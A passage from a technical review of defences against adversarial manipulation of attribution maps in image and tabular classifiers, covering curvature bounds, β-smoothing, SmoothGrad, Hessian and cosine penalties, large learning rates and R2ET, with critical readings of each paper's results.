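Here h is the attribution map and g is the network's vector of outputs. The first term draws the map towards the target. The second, with weight γ, keeps all the class scores close to their original values, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues had only required the predicted class to stay the same. Dombrowski and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet images for each of six attribution methods, and could, for example, give a picture of a dog the attribution map of a cat picture. The new maps closely resembled their targets, the predicted class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001.

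Since the output hardly changes, the attack moves the image along a surface of inputs with the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to the contour line. If a short move along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must bend sharply. For max(x₁, x₂), the contour line for an output of 1 has a right-angled corner at (1, 1), and the inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) lie on either side of that corner.

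### A bound in three lines

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a simpler argument that also covers perturbations that change the output. It uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives ∂²S/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, which describes how each component of the gradient changes as each feature changes. Let ‖H‖ be the square root of the sum of its squared entries (the Frobenius norm), and suppose that ‖H‖ never exceeds some number H*. Then, for any perturbation δ,

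∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + tδ) δ dt

‖∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x)‖ ≤ ∫₀¹ ‖H(x + tδ)‖ · ‖δ‖ dt

‖∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x)‖ ≤ H* · ‖δ‖

The first line adds up the changes in the gradient along the segment from x to x + δ. The second holds because multiplying a vector by a matrix scales its length by at most the matrix's norm, and the third replaces the norm at each point with its maximum. H* is therefore a Lipschitz constant for the input gradient. The bound applies to both random noise and deliberate attacks, but the model must be twice differentiable, and its curvature must not exceed H* anywhere on the segment.

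The max function, which equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has no such H*. A standard way to smooth a ReLU is to replace it with the softplus function, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βt)), which rounds off the kink at t = 0 and approaches the ReLU as β grows. The maximum then becomes

(1/β) ln(e^(βx₁) + e^(βx₂))

and its Hessian norm is at most β/2. The table shows the score that the input gradient gives to the first feature at each of the two inputs, and the output, which is the same at both.

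| β | Score of x₁ at (1.00, 0.99) | Score of x₁ at (0.99, 1.00) | Output | Largest Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 1.688 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 1.064 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1.003 | 50 |
| no smoothing | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | unlimited |

At β = 10, the bound on the gradient's change is 5 × 0.01414 = 0.0707, and the gradient changes by 0.0706. The first feature's score moves from 0.525 to 0.475 instead of from 1 to 0. However, the output is 1.064 instead of 1.00, so smoothing has changed the model as well as its explanation. A larger β keeps the output more accurate but lets the scores move further.

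The two features still switch order in every row, as they did with the Shapley values, because a bound on curvature limits changes in the scores but not in their ranking.

### Smoothing only the explanation

In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed β-smoothing, which keeps the predictions intact by using the smoothed network only for the explanation. The original ReLU network makes the prediction, and a copy with the same weights but softplus activations produces the attribution map. They found that a β of about 1 works well. Lowering β on a manipulated image brought back the map of the original image. Even when the attacker knew about the smoothing and targeted the smoothed map directly, the attack was much less successful than on an unsmoothed map.

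SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, was about as robust as β-smoothing. It typically needs 10 to 50 copies, whereas β-smoothing needs only one forward and backward pass. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) proved in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* that the SmoothGrad map is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the original model's output averaged over Gaussian noise in the input. If the original output never exceeds F in absolute value and the noise has standard deviation σ, the map's Lipschitz constant is at most 2F/σ², so more noise gives a tighter bound. On a pretrained ImageNet network, SmoothGrad and a variant with uniform noise withstood attacks better than plain gradients or IG on most measures.

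These methods all explain a smoother model than the one that made the prediction. In the max example, the user would see (0.525, 0.475) for a model whose gradient is (1, 0). How much this matters depends on how much the two models differ, and in deep networks they can differ greatly. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that in DenseNet-121, a deep image classifier, the smoothed network's maps stopped resembling the original ones when β was too low.

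Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found a more extreme case. They smoothed the activations of a trained ResNet50 and used the smoothed network for predictions as well as attributions. The attributions became almost perfectly robust, but accuracy fell from 77% to 10%. Someone who applied the same smoothing only to the explanations would keep the 77% accuracy and might never notice that the stable maps came from a network that performs no better than chance.

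### Training a smoother network

Training with the smooth activations in place avoids this mismatch, because the same network then makes and explains the predictions. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this in 2020. To decide what else to control, they derived a bound on the Hessian of a fully connected network with L layers of weights W₁, …, W_L and softplus activations:

‖H‖ ≤ (β/4) · Σₘ₌₁ᴸ ( ‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖Wₘ‖² · ‖Wₘ₊₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖ )

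Reducing β or the weights lowers the bound. Weight decay, an old technique, shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. It also helps in a ReLU network, where the gradient changes only at kinks, because the size of the weights limits how much the gradient can change at each kink.

The bound is far too loose to use as a guarantee. For six layers with weight norms of 11 and β = 10, the upper limit on the Hessian norm is more than 8 trillion. Dombrowski and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network with an average weight norm of about 11, and its estimated Hessian norm was 92. The formula helps identify what to reduce, but it does not give a realistic value of H*.

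β alone does not determine the curvature. A network with β = 10 computes exactly the same function as one with β = 1 whose first-layer weights are 10 times larger, whose last-layer weights are 10 times smaller, and whose biases are rescaled to match. Training could in principle undo the smoothing this way, but Dombrowski and colleagues compared the weights of their trained networks and found that it had not.

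Their third technique penalises the curvature directly, by adding ζ‖H‖² to the loss at each training image. Computing the full Hessian H would take a backward pass through the network for every pixel. But if v is a random vector with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖Hv‖² is exactly ‖H‖², and computing Hv takes only two backward passes. With a single random vector per image, the estimate of the norm was accurate to within about 6%.

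Dombrowski and colleagues trained well over a hundred versions of the network on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range to each test image and measured the Pearson correlation between the gradient maps before and after. These versions show what each technique contributes:

| Weight decay | Activation | Hessian penalty ζ | Clean accuracy | Correlation under noise |
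|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ReLU | None | 85.75% | 0.32 |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | None | 88.63% | 0.45 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 10 | None | 88.84% | 0.49 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 0.5 | None | 85.36% | 0.67 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0.000001 | 88.24% | 0.73 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0001 | 86.54% | 0.88 |

Moderate weight decay improves both accuracy and stability, so there is little reason not to use it. The Hessian penalty improves stability much more, and reduces accuracy only slightly when it is weak. Smoothing the activations alone doesn't help much until the smoothing is strong, and by then accuracy has fallen by over three points. The network with ζ = 0.000001 also had more stable IG maps, with a correlation of 0.82 compared with 0.53 for the network that used none of the three techniques.

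Dombrowski and colleagues call the noisy images adversarially perturbed, but they did not search for harmful perturbations, so this experiment measures stability under noise rather than resistance to attack. The bound would cover both if the curvature were low everywhere, but the penalty lowers it only at the training images, and an attacker can look for a nearby point where it is higher.

### The direction of greatest curvature

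The Frobenius norm combines the curvature in all directions, but an attacker needs only one direction in which the gradient changes quickly. Wang and colleagues therefore penalised the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, H, which measures the curvature in the worst direction. Over a very short step δ, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ. For a step of a given length, this change is largest along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. The penalty therefore solves the inner maximisation with a formula instead of an attack, but only for an approximation of the model in which the Hessian is constant.

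The method, Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), also works on ReLU networks. Within each linear piece of such a network, the class scores have no curvature at all. The training loss does, because it passes the scores through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities. Wang and colleagues used a known formula for this part of the Hessian:

H ≈ W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ

Here p is the vector of class probabilities and W contains the gradients of the class scores. The formula treats W as constant, so it leaves out the kinks, where W jumps.

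The max function shows how much this can matter. Suppose a classifier gives "yes" a score of max(x₁, x₂) and "no" a score of 0, and the correct answer is "yes". At (1.00, 0.99) the probability of "yes" is 0.731, and the formula gives a largest eigenvalue of 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197. Based on that eigenvalue, the gradient of the loss should change by at most 0.003 over the distance of 0.014 to the other input. It changes by 0.38, over a hundred times as much, because the move crosses the corner. An SSR penalty at the first input would barely reflect this change.

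Even so, SSR helped against deliberate attacks. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and attacked 500 images with both Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack and the targeted attack of 2019, allowing pixel changes of 2 to 16 on the scale of 0 to 255. SSR improved on ordinary training by nearly every measure and was about as good as adversarial training. RAR's IG-NORM was the most robust, but it was less accurate and took much longer to train. It was also so sensitive to the initial weights that Wang and colleagues reported only the best of several attempts, which makes its results look better than those of a typical run.

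An inner maximisation over the change in the gradient would need a model with smooth activations, and Wang and colleagues thought it would take too much computation for most users. SSR and the Hessian penalty use a measurement at the training image itself instead of searching for the worst perturbation.

### Turning and shrinking

Two of the networks that Dombrowski and colleagues trained, both with β = 10, raise a problem for any penalty on the Hessian:

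| Training | Average weight norm | Hessian norm | Correlation under noise | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.005, no Hessian penalty | 4.81 | 9.54 | 0.64 | 86.13% |
| No weight decay, Hessian penalty of 0.00001 | 20.59 | 8.49 | 0.84 | 85.56% |

Two models can have almost the same curvature even though one has much more stable explanations. *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (Joo, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) offers a likely reason. The Hessian norm, which measures curvature, can fall because the gradient turns more slowly or because it is shorter. People usually rescale an attribution map before viewing it, so a shorter gradient produces the same picture and only changes in its direction matter.

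A network can satisfy a penalty on the ordinary distance between gradients without making its explanations more robust. Joo and colleagues proved this by multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant. The gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the max example are 1.41 apart. If the constant is 0.01, they become (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), which are only 0.014 apart, and any Hessian norm also falls by a factor of 100. The model still ranks the classes in the same order, and the two maps differ as much as before relative to their size.

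They therefore defined a cosine robust criterion (CRC), which depends only on the angle between the gradient at x and the gradient at x + δ:

CRC = ½ (1 − cos(angle))

CRC is 0 if the gradients point the same way, ½ if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposed. For the max function it is ½ whatever the scale, and for the smoothed version with β = 10 it is 0.0025. Joo and colleagues proved that for a short perturbation of length ε, CRC is at most about ε‖H‖/‖∇S‖. Curvature therefore matters relative to the length of the gradient, and a penalty that shrinks both by the same factor leaves this bound unchanged.

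A network trained with CRC alone could keep the direction of its gradient constant around each training image while the gradient shrinks to almost nothing at the edge of that region, and just beyond the edge the direction could flip. Joo and colleagues therefore penalised both CRC and the ordinary distance between the gradients. They calculated both at one random perturbation per training step instead of searching for the worst one, so this method has no inner maximisation either. Random perturbations still allow gradients to be compared across a finite distance, which can reveal a kink that the Hessian at a single point would miss.

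Their comparison included ATEX (Adversarial Training on EXplanation), which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2022, and the alignment method of Singh and colleagues, which attacks every image during training. Joo and colleagues describe ATEX as a form of knowledge distillation, in which a new network learns from the outputs of a trained teacher, with inputs chosen according to the teacher's geometry. All the networks had softplus activations.

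Joo and colleagues measured stability by the cosine similarity of gradient maps under random noise. They measured resistance to attack with an insertion test, which starts from a blank image, adds pixels in order of their attribution and records the network's average probability for the correct class. A map scores highly if the useful pixels appear early. They then repeated the test using the pixel order from an attacked image's map. The attack had 100 steps and could change each pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, by up to 4 for the small network and 2 for ResNet18.

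| CIFAR-10 network | Training | Clean accuracy | Similarity under noise | Insertion score | Insertion score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Ordinary | 86.8% | 0.760 | 35.5 | 29.1 |
| Small | ATEX | 88.0% | 0.771 | 35.0 | 28.9 |
| Small | Singh and colleagues | 86.3% | 0.837 | 37.9 | 34.0 |
| Small | Hessian penalty | 86.3% | 0.872 | 37.6 | 31.7 |
| Small | Distance and CRC | 86.1% | 0.895 | 43.3 | 35.8 |
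| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.724 | 40.8 | 31.7 |
| ResNet18 | Hessian penalty | 93.3% | 0.864 | 46.6 | 38.3 |
| ResNet18 | Distance only | 93.3% | 0.908 | 49.3 | 43.3 |
| ResNet18 | Distance and CRC | 93.0% | 0.931 | 53.4 | 48.9 |

The combination of distance and CRC has the highest scores on both networks. On ResNet18, however, the ordinary distance accounts for most of the gain in stability. In theory, a network could satisfy that penalty just by shrinking its gradients, but this one evidently did not shrink them much. ATEX improved accuracy but barely improved the attributions. A later section describes how CRC and ATEX performed against stronger attacks.

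CRC did not consistently reduce the effect of the attack. On ResNet18, the attack lowered the ordinary network's score by 9.1 points and that of the network with CRC by only 4.5. On the small network, it lowered the ordinary network's score by 6.4 points and that of the network with CRC by 7.5, though the latter still scored highest because it had started so far ahead. Singh and colleagues' method lost the least there, 3.9 points, but was less stable than the Hessian penalty under random noise. This is a single experiment with a weak attack, but it fits the expectation that training against deliberate attacks helps most against deliberate attacks. Joo and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its stability under noise, and those may not be the settings that best resist an attacker.

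Training against attacks takes far longer, though. On ResNet18 with CIFAR-10, Singh and colleagues' method took 26 times as long as ordinary training, the Hessian penalty 9 times and the combined method 4 times. The shorter training time let Joo and colleagues test the combined method on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where it raised the similarity under noise from 0.790 to 0.942 and lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 78.0%.

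When the weight on CRC was too large, some networks produced maps that highlighted the edges of the image regardless of what it showed. These networks had very high stability scores but low insertion scores. Their maps were close to the extreme case of a method that returns the same attribution scores for every input, yet a test of stability alone would have ranked the networks among the best.

### Large learning rates

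All these methods add something to ordinary training. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that a large learning rate can achieve much of the same effect without extra computation. The learning rate η sets the size of gradient descent's steps. For a single parameter θ with the loss ½aθ², where a is the curvature, each step replaces θ with (1 − ηa)θ. If a is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so every step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it. With η = 0.1, training cannot settle in any minimum whose curvature exceeds 20. A larger learning rate lowers this limit, so training can settle only in flatter minima.

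This is curvature with respect to the parameters, whereas attributions depend on curvature with respect to the input. The two are related in a model that computes w·x, because weights and inputs play the same role in it. If the second derivative of the loss with respect to w·x is k, the Hessian with respect to the weights has norm k‖x‖² and the Hessian with respect to the input has norm k‖w‖². The input curvature is therefore the parameter curvature multiplied by ‖w‖²/‖x‖². If a larger learning rate lowers the parameter curvature without raising this ratio, it must lower the input curvature too.

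Mehrpanah and colleagues proved a version of this for deep networks, with a sum of similar ratios over the layers replacing ‖x‖²/‖w‖². A network trained with a larger learning rate should have an expected input curvature no higher than one trained with a smaller rate, up to constant factors. The proof assumes that training has nearly converged, that the loss is twice differentiable and that the sum of ratios does not fall as the learning rate rises. The last assumption depends on how training changes the network and may not always hold, so the case for the method relies heavily on experiments.

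They called the method implicit curvature regularisation (ICR) and compared it with six alternatives on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The networks were a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. To measure sensitivity, they searched for the small perturbation that most changed the direction of the gradient map, with a penalty for changing the prediction. Sensitivity scores run from 0 to about 2, and lower is better.

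| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | None |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | None |
| Smooth activations added after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 | None |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | Second derivatives |
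| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | Extra passes to attack the input |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 | Extra passes to perturb the parameters |
| Large learning rate (ICR) | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | None |

Adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimisation both include an inner maximisation, but of the classification loss rather than the change in attribution. Sharpness-aware minimisation also perturbs the parameters instead of the input.

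ICR is nearly as accurate as the gradient penalty, which took about four times as long to train. It is also among the least sensitive methods on both networks. On the transformer, however, even the ordinary network scored only 0.11, so there was little to improve. The ResNet50 scores also vary widely, with a reported spread of 0.5 around the ordinary network's 0.61 and 0.2 around ICR's 0.10. The comparison leaves out RAR, CRC and the penalties on the Hessian itself, so it does not show that a large learning rate can replace them.

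The gain in accuracy, from 77% to 83%, suggests that the ordinary network's learning rate was too low. Mehrpanah and colleagues list the learning rate as a setting to tune for every method except the ordinary baseline. Part of their result may be that a well-tuned ordinary network is much more robust than a badly tuned one. This would matter for the whole field, since a new defence can look impressive merely because its inventors tuned its learning rate more carefully than the baseline's. Mehrpanah and colleagues say earlier work has largely failed to report how much such choices matter.

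Their attack may also underestimate the sensitivity of the ReLU networks. They took gradients of log-probabilities instead of class scores, which gave the attack non-zero second derivatives without any smoothing. In a ReLU network like ResNet50, those derivatives come only from the final softmax and carry no information about where the kinks are, as in the SSR example. The attack may therefore miss perturbations that a smoothed copy of the network would have helped it find.

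### Why attention weights do not benefit

People often use attention weights instead of gradients to explain a transformer's output. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, and its attention weights determine how much each patch draws on the others at a given layer. A softmax makes the weights positive and ensures they add up to 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that the robustness of these weights depends on their entropy, which is highest when they are spread evenly and lowest when they are concentrated on one patch.

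The attention weights can move further when their minimum entropy is lower. With two patches, if the entropy can never fall below that of the weights (0.6, 0.4), an attacker could at most change them to (0.4, 0.6), a distance of 0.28. If it can fall as low as that of (0.9, 0.1), the attacker might change those weights to (0.1, 0.9), a distance of 1.13. An earlier theorem links this minimum to the size of the matrices that produce the attention scores, and Mehrpanah and colleagues found that this size grows with the learning rate. The large learning rates that make gradient maps more robust can therefore make attention maps more fragile.

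The proposition concerns which weights are possible, but a small change to the image may not be able to produce all of them. So it does not prove that every low-entropy network is fragile, and Mehrpanah and colleagues claim only that the gain often fails to carry over. In their experiments, softmax attention did become more sensitive as its weights became less even.

Mehrpanah and colleagues traced the problem to the requirement that attention weights add to 1. When they replaced softmax attention with a version that has no such requirement, a large learning rate made the attention maps more robust as well. The improvement depended strongly on the choice of activation function, and large learning rates sometimes made training unstable. The change also makes it impossible to reuse the weights of pretrained transformers. They offer it as a test of their explanation rather than a finished defence,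 and they have not yet tried ICR on pretrained transformers or on the full ImageNet dataset.

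## Protecting the order of the most important features

Low curvature stops attribution scores from moving far, but the two features in the smoothed max function still swapped ranks. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) argues that such swaps are what matter, because people read only the few features at the top of an explanation. Its method, R2ET (Robust Ranking Explanation via Thickness), trains a network to keep the same features at the top. The first author, Chao Chen, is not the Chen who worked on RAR.

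### Small distances, different leaders

Suppose a loan model's attribution gives income, debts and savings the scores 0.50, 0.48 and 0.10. An attacker lowers the income score by 0.011 and raises the debts score by the same amount. Debts now rank first, yet the Euclidean distance between the original and altered attributions is only 0.016. Doubling every score instead would give a distance of 0.70, about 45 times as large, without changing the order of the features.

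Measures that ignore scale solve only part of this problem. The cosine criterion CRC is correctly 0 when every score doubles, but it is only about 0.0001 when debts overtake income as the most important feature, so a penalty on the angle between attributions would barely increase.

In images, too, a saliency map can be closer to the original yet keep fewer of its most important pixels. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, compares two altered maps with an original. The map at a distance of 0.10 kept 92% of the top 50 pixels, while the one at 0.07 kept only 36%.

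How much a change of order matters depends on what the user sees. A borrower who gets only a ranked list of reasons would be misled if debts and income swapped places. If the list also showed the scores, the borrower would see that the two were almost equal before and after the swap, so the change would do very little harm. The argument for protecting rankings is therefore strongest where an explanation shows the order without the scores.

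### Ranking thickness

R2ET starts from the gap between the scores of two features, h(x, i, j) = Iᵢ(x) − Iⱼ(x), where feature i ranks above feature j at the original input x. An attacker has to make this gap negative. The ranking thickness of the pair is the average gap along the straight line from x to a perturbed input x′, averaged again over the possible choices of x′:

Θ(i, j) = E over x′ of [ ∫₀¹ h(x + t(x′ − x), i, j) dt ]

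The top-k thickness is the mean of Θ over all pairs of one top-k feature and one feature outside the top k. Changes of order within the top k don't affect it, so it measures only how well membership of the top k is preserved. Thickness can describe either stability under random noise or resistance to an attack, depending on which produces the perturbed inputs.

Another version of the measure defines Θ as the share of the line on which feature i ranks above feature j. This share is easier to interpret, but it changes in jumps, which gradient descent cannot handle, so Chen and colleagues train with the gap between the two features' scores. Using the gap reintroduces some of the problem with distances, because doubling every score doubles the thickness without making the order any safer relative to the scores.

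Averaging over pairs also hides small gaps. With k = 1, the scores (0.50, 0.48, 0.10) have gaps of 0.02 and 0.40 between the top feature and the others, while the scores (0.50, 0.30, 0.28) have gaps of 0.20 and 0.22. The mean gap is 0.21 in both cases, but changing the top feature takes a shift ten times as large in the second. The R2ET-mm variant reduces this problem by comparing only pairs of features close to the cut-off between the top k and the rest.

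### Training without an attack

Computing Θ directly would be slow. With ten perturbed inputs per training example and ten points on each line, it would take 200 backward passes through the network. Chen and colleagues therefore replace it with an estimate that needs only the original input. Let Hᵢ be the i-th row of the Hessian, which describes how the score of feature i changes with the input. After a small move tδ, the gap is approximately

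h(x, i, j) + tδ · (Hᵢ(x) − Hⱼ(x))

Averaging over t from 0 to 1 turns t into ½. The worst δ of length ε points directly against Hᵢ − Hⱼ, which gives

Θ(i, j) ≥ h(x, i, j) − (ε/2) · ‖Hᵢ(x) − Hⱼ(x)‖

Training can raise the right-hand side by widening the gap or by bringing the two rows closer together. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, the first version of the work, explain why they did not pursue the second option literally. Making the rows equal for every pair would force all the entries of the Hessian to be the same number. They penalise the size of the whole Hessian instead, so the loss for one example becomes

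L(x) − λ₁ · Σ h(x, i, j) + λ₂ · ‖H(x)‖

The sum runs over the same pairs as the top-k thickness. Setting λ₁ to zero leaves the Hessian penalty of Dombrowski and colleagues, and setting λ₂ to zero leaves only the gap term. R2ET estimates the Hessian norm from the change in the gradient over one tiny step, so the two terms together add two backward passes per example, according to the R2ET paper.

At each training step, R2ET uses the previous step's feature ranking as the one to preserve. Because no one specifies which features should rank highest, the method can entrench those that ranked highly early in training, whether or not they are good ones.

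The inequality can also fail because it treats the Hessian as constant between x and x′. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1.00, 0.99), the gap is 1 and the Hessian is zero, so the formula gives a thickness of at least 1. But between that point and (0.99, 1.00), the gap is 1 for half the distance and −1 for the other half, so the true average is 0. Smoothing the function with β = 100 lowers the formula's value to 0.069, and β = 10 lowers it to 0.0001, while the true average stays at 0. The estimate is accurate only if the network is already smooth over the distance an attacker can move the input.

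### The arms-race objection

Chen and colleagues object to adversarial training for two reasons. It requires a lot of computation, since earlier methods took about 40 steps to search for a harmful perturbation for every training example in every epoch. It also leads to an arms race, in which defenders train a network to resist one attack, attackers respond with a stronger one, and the defenders have to train again.

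Robust optimisation does require more computation, and relying on a weak attack is dangerous. But the arms-race objection applies to the approximate search for the worst perturbation, not to robust optimisation itself. How far training against one attack protects against others has to be tested by experiment, as in the comparison in the next section.

In place of an attack, Chen and colleagues offer a guarantee. They prove that no perturbation can change the order of any pair of features if its length is at most

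the minimum over pairs (i, j) of h(x, i, j) / max over x′ of ‖Hᵢ(x′) − Hⱼ(x′)‖

where x′ ranges over the neighbourhood of x. Unlike the estimate used in training, this accounts for curvature throughout the neighbourhood, and it holds against every attack. It can be very precise. For the smoothed max function with β = 10, the gap at (1.00, 0.99) is 0.05 and the denominator is at most 7.07, so the order is safe up to a distance of 0.0071. The nearest input at which the features tie is just that far away.

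In a deep network, though, finding the denominator means finding the greatest curvature anywhere in the neighbourhood, which is as hard as the search that R2ET is supposed to avoid. The general formula for bounding a network's Hessian is far too loose to help. Chen and colleagues do not report a guaranteed distance for any of their networks. They tried maximising the ratio directly, but training became unstable and hardly converged, so R2ET instead uses the gap and the curvature at the training input. The guarantee applies to any smooth network, trained with R2ET or not, but does not specify how large the safe distance is.

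The R2ET paper also claims that the method's loss is equivalent to a form of adversarial training. The proof again assumes that the Hessian is constant. It also gives each pair of features its own perturbation and splits one budget among all the pairs, whereas a real attacker makes a single change that affects every pair at full strength.

Another theorem gives an upper limit on the number of steps a particular attack algorithm needs before it stops making progress. The limit rises as the range of possible gaps widens, and Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that wide gaps make attacks harder. But an attack that takes at most 1,000 steps could still take only ten, so a defender would need a lower limit.

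### Results on eight datasets

The experiments covered a wider range of data than most work on attributional robustness:

- three tables with 16 to 28 features: Adult, Bank and COMPAS
- three image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the medical scans of ROCT
- two sets of brain networks with thousands of features: ADHD and BP

For ROCT, the explanation ranked 512 neurons in a late layer instead of pixels. On MNIST and the brain networks, the model predicted whether two inputs belonged to the same class.

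Chen and colleagues attacked each network in two ways, with up to 1,000 steps on the tabular datasets and up to 100 on the others. They used a ranking attack to shrink the total gap between the top-k features and the rest, and a distance attack to move the attribution as far as possible. The table shows the percentage top-k intersection after the ranking attack, with k = 8 for the tabular datasets and 50 for the others.

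| Dataset | Ordinary | Softplus | Hessian penalty | Adversarial | R2ET, gap term only | Full R2ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6 | 97.4 | 87.1 | 68.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 |
| Bank | 83.0 | 95.4 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 99.5 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 56.0 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 61.6 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| ROCT | 71.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 79.3 |
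| ADHD | 45.5 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 59.4 | 60.7 | 71.6 |
| BP | 69.4 | 68.7 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 |

Some form of R2ET has the highest score on six of the eight datasets, counting the two versions of R2ET-mm, which reached 78.0% on CIFAR-10. But on four of those six it leads the best alternative by less than a point, and testing four versions gave R2ET more chances to lead. The full method did worse than Softplus on all three tabular datasets, and worse than ordinary training on Bank. On images, a Hessian penalty alone achieves nearly as much as R2ET.

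Chen and colleagues recommend the gap term alone for data with few features and the full method for data with many. They reason that gaps are easy to maintain among 20 features, where a Hessian penalty tends to shrink them, but hard to maintain among thousands. The results on the tabular datasets fit this advice, but they also prompted it.

The values of k fit poorly with the premise that people read only the top few features. On COMPAS, k is 8 out of 16 features, so the top eight in two random rankings would overlap by 50% on average. When Chen and colleagues looked at only the top two features on COMPAS, full R2ET scored 79.4%, while weight decay and Softplus each scored 100%.

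The comparison with adversarial training is also weak. Chen and colleagues used a fast version with a single-step attack because its training time is similar to R2ET's, but they acknowledge that it is unstable. This version trains the network to classify inputs whose explanations an attacker has changed, but its loss does not reward keeping the explanation the same. They did not test RAR, FAR or the alignment method of Singh and colleagues, so the experiment is not evidence that R2ET can replace those methods.

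### A different attack on the same networks

The ranking attack minimises the same sum of gaps that R2ET is trained to widen, so the distance attack is a more independent test, though it was usually weaker. On ADHD, the ordinary network kept 81.1% of its top features under the distance attack and only 45.5% under the ranking attack. This is the best evidence for the claim that distance is a poor measure of what users see, since a defender who tested only with the distance attack would have thought the network fairly robust. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks did about equal damage, with the network keeping 68.3% and 66.5% of its top features.

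On ROCT, the distance attack was stronger against every defended network. Under this attack, the ordinary network kept 77.7% of its top neurons, the network with a Hessian penalty kept 78.0%, and full R2ET kept 70.9%. The other three versions of R2ET kept between 60.2% and 70.9%. R2ET therefore helped against the attack that matched its training but made the network less robust against a different one, as Chen and colleagues' arms-race objection predicts for adversarial training.

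Something similar happened when Chen and colleagues trained on gradient maps and then attacked IG maps. On MNIST the protection carried over, with full R2ET scoring 90.4% and ordinary training 82.8%. On Adult, full R2ET scored 54.0% and ordinary training 71.8%, although they write that R2ET and its variants "consistently achieve the highest" scores whichever explanation method they use.

They also tested whether thickness predicts how long an explanation withstands attack. For R2ET on COMPAS, the correlation between an input's thickness and the number of attack steps before the top k first changed was 0.89, against 0.06 for the Hessian norm. The high correlation is partly a result of measuring thickness along the path to an attacked input. If the ranking holds for most of that path, the attack has needed many steps to break it. When they measured thickness with random noise instead, the average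 gave a correlation of 0.31 on COMPAS and 0.11 on BP, where it was no better than the Hessian norm's 0.13.

### What "for free" covers

R2ET does not search for attacks during training and, unlike SmoothGrad, needs no extra computation to produce an explanation afterwards. It still adds two backward passes to the one in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues report no training times, and the number of passes can be a poor guide to them. The Hessian penalty that Joo and colleagues tested slowed training ninefold, although it was estimated differently.

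An owner can also apply R2ET to a model that is already trained. Retraining ordinary networks for at most ten epochs with the gap term alone brought the top-8 intersection to 100% on Adult and Bank and 97.8% on COMPAS. For small tabular datasets, this is probably the way to use the method that takes the least compute.

The loss of accuracy is mostly small. Chen and colleagues measured it by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. They state that, except for the Hessian penalty on BP, no network they report falls more than 0.02 below the ordinary one. Their detailed results contradict this for ADHD, the dataset with R2ET's most impressive gain. The AUC there fell from 0.766 with ordinary training to 0.717 with full R2ET, below the minimum of 0.74 that they had set for that dataset. The Hessian penalty kept an AUC of 0.762, so R2ET gained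 thirteen points of top-k intersection over it but lost more than four points of AUC.

Searches by title and by method name found no test of R2ET by another group in 2025 or 2026.

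## The 2026 comparison of defences

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own defence, often against an attack they chose themselves. *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) compares nine training methods, including RAR, FAR, ATEX and CRC, using the same attacks and networks. To the researchers' surprise, ordinary adversarial training, which ignores explanations, protected explanations better than nearly all the methods designed to do so.

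### Four kinds of attack

The group, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, trained three ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10, each with a clean accuracy of at least 91.57%, and explained their predictions with Grad-CAM. They chose Grad-CAM because it is popular, quick to compute and known to be easy to manipulate. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, and might have any of four goals:

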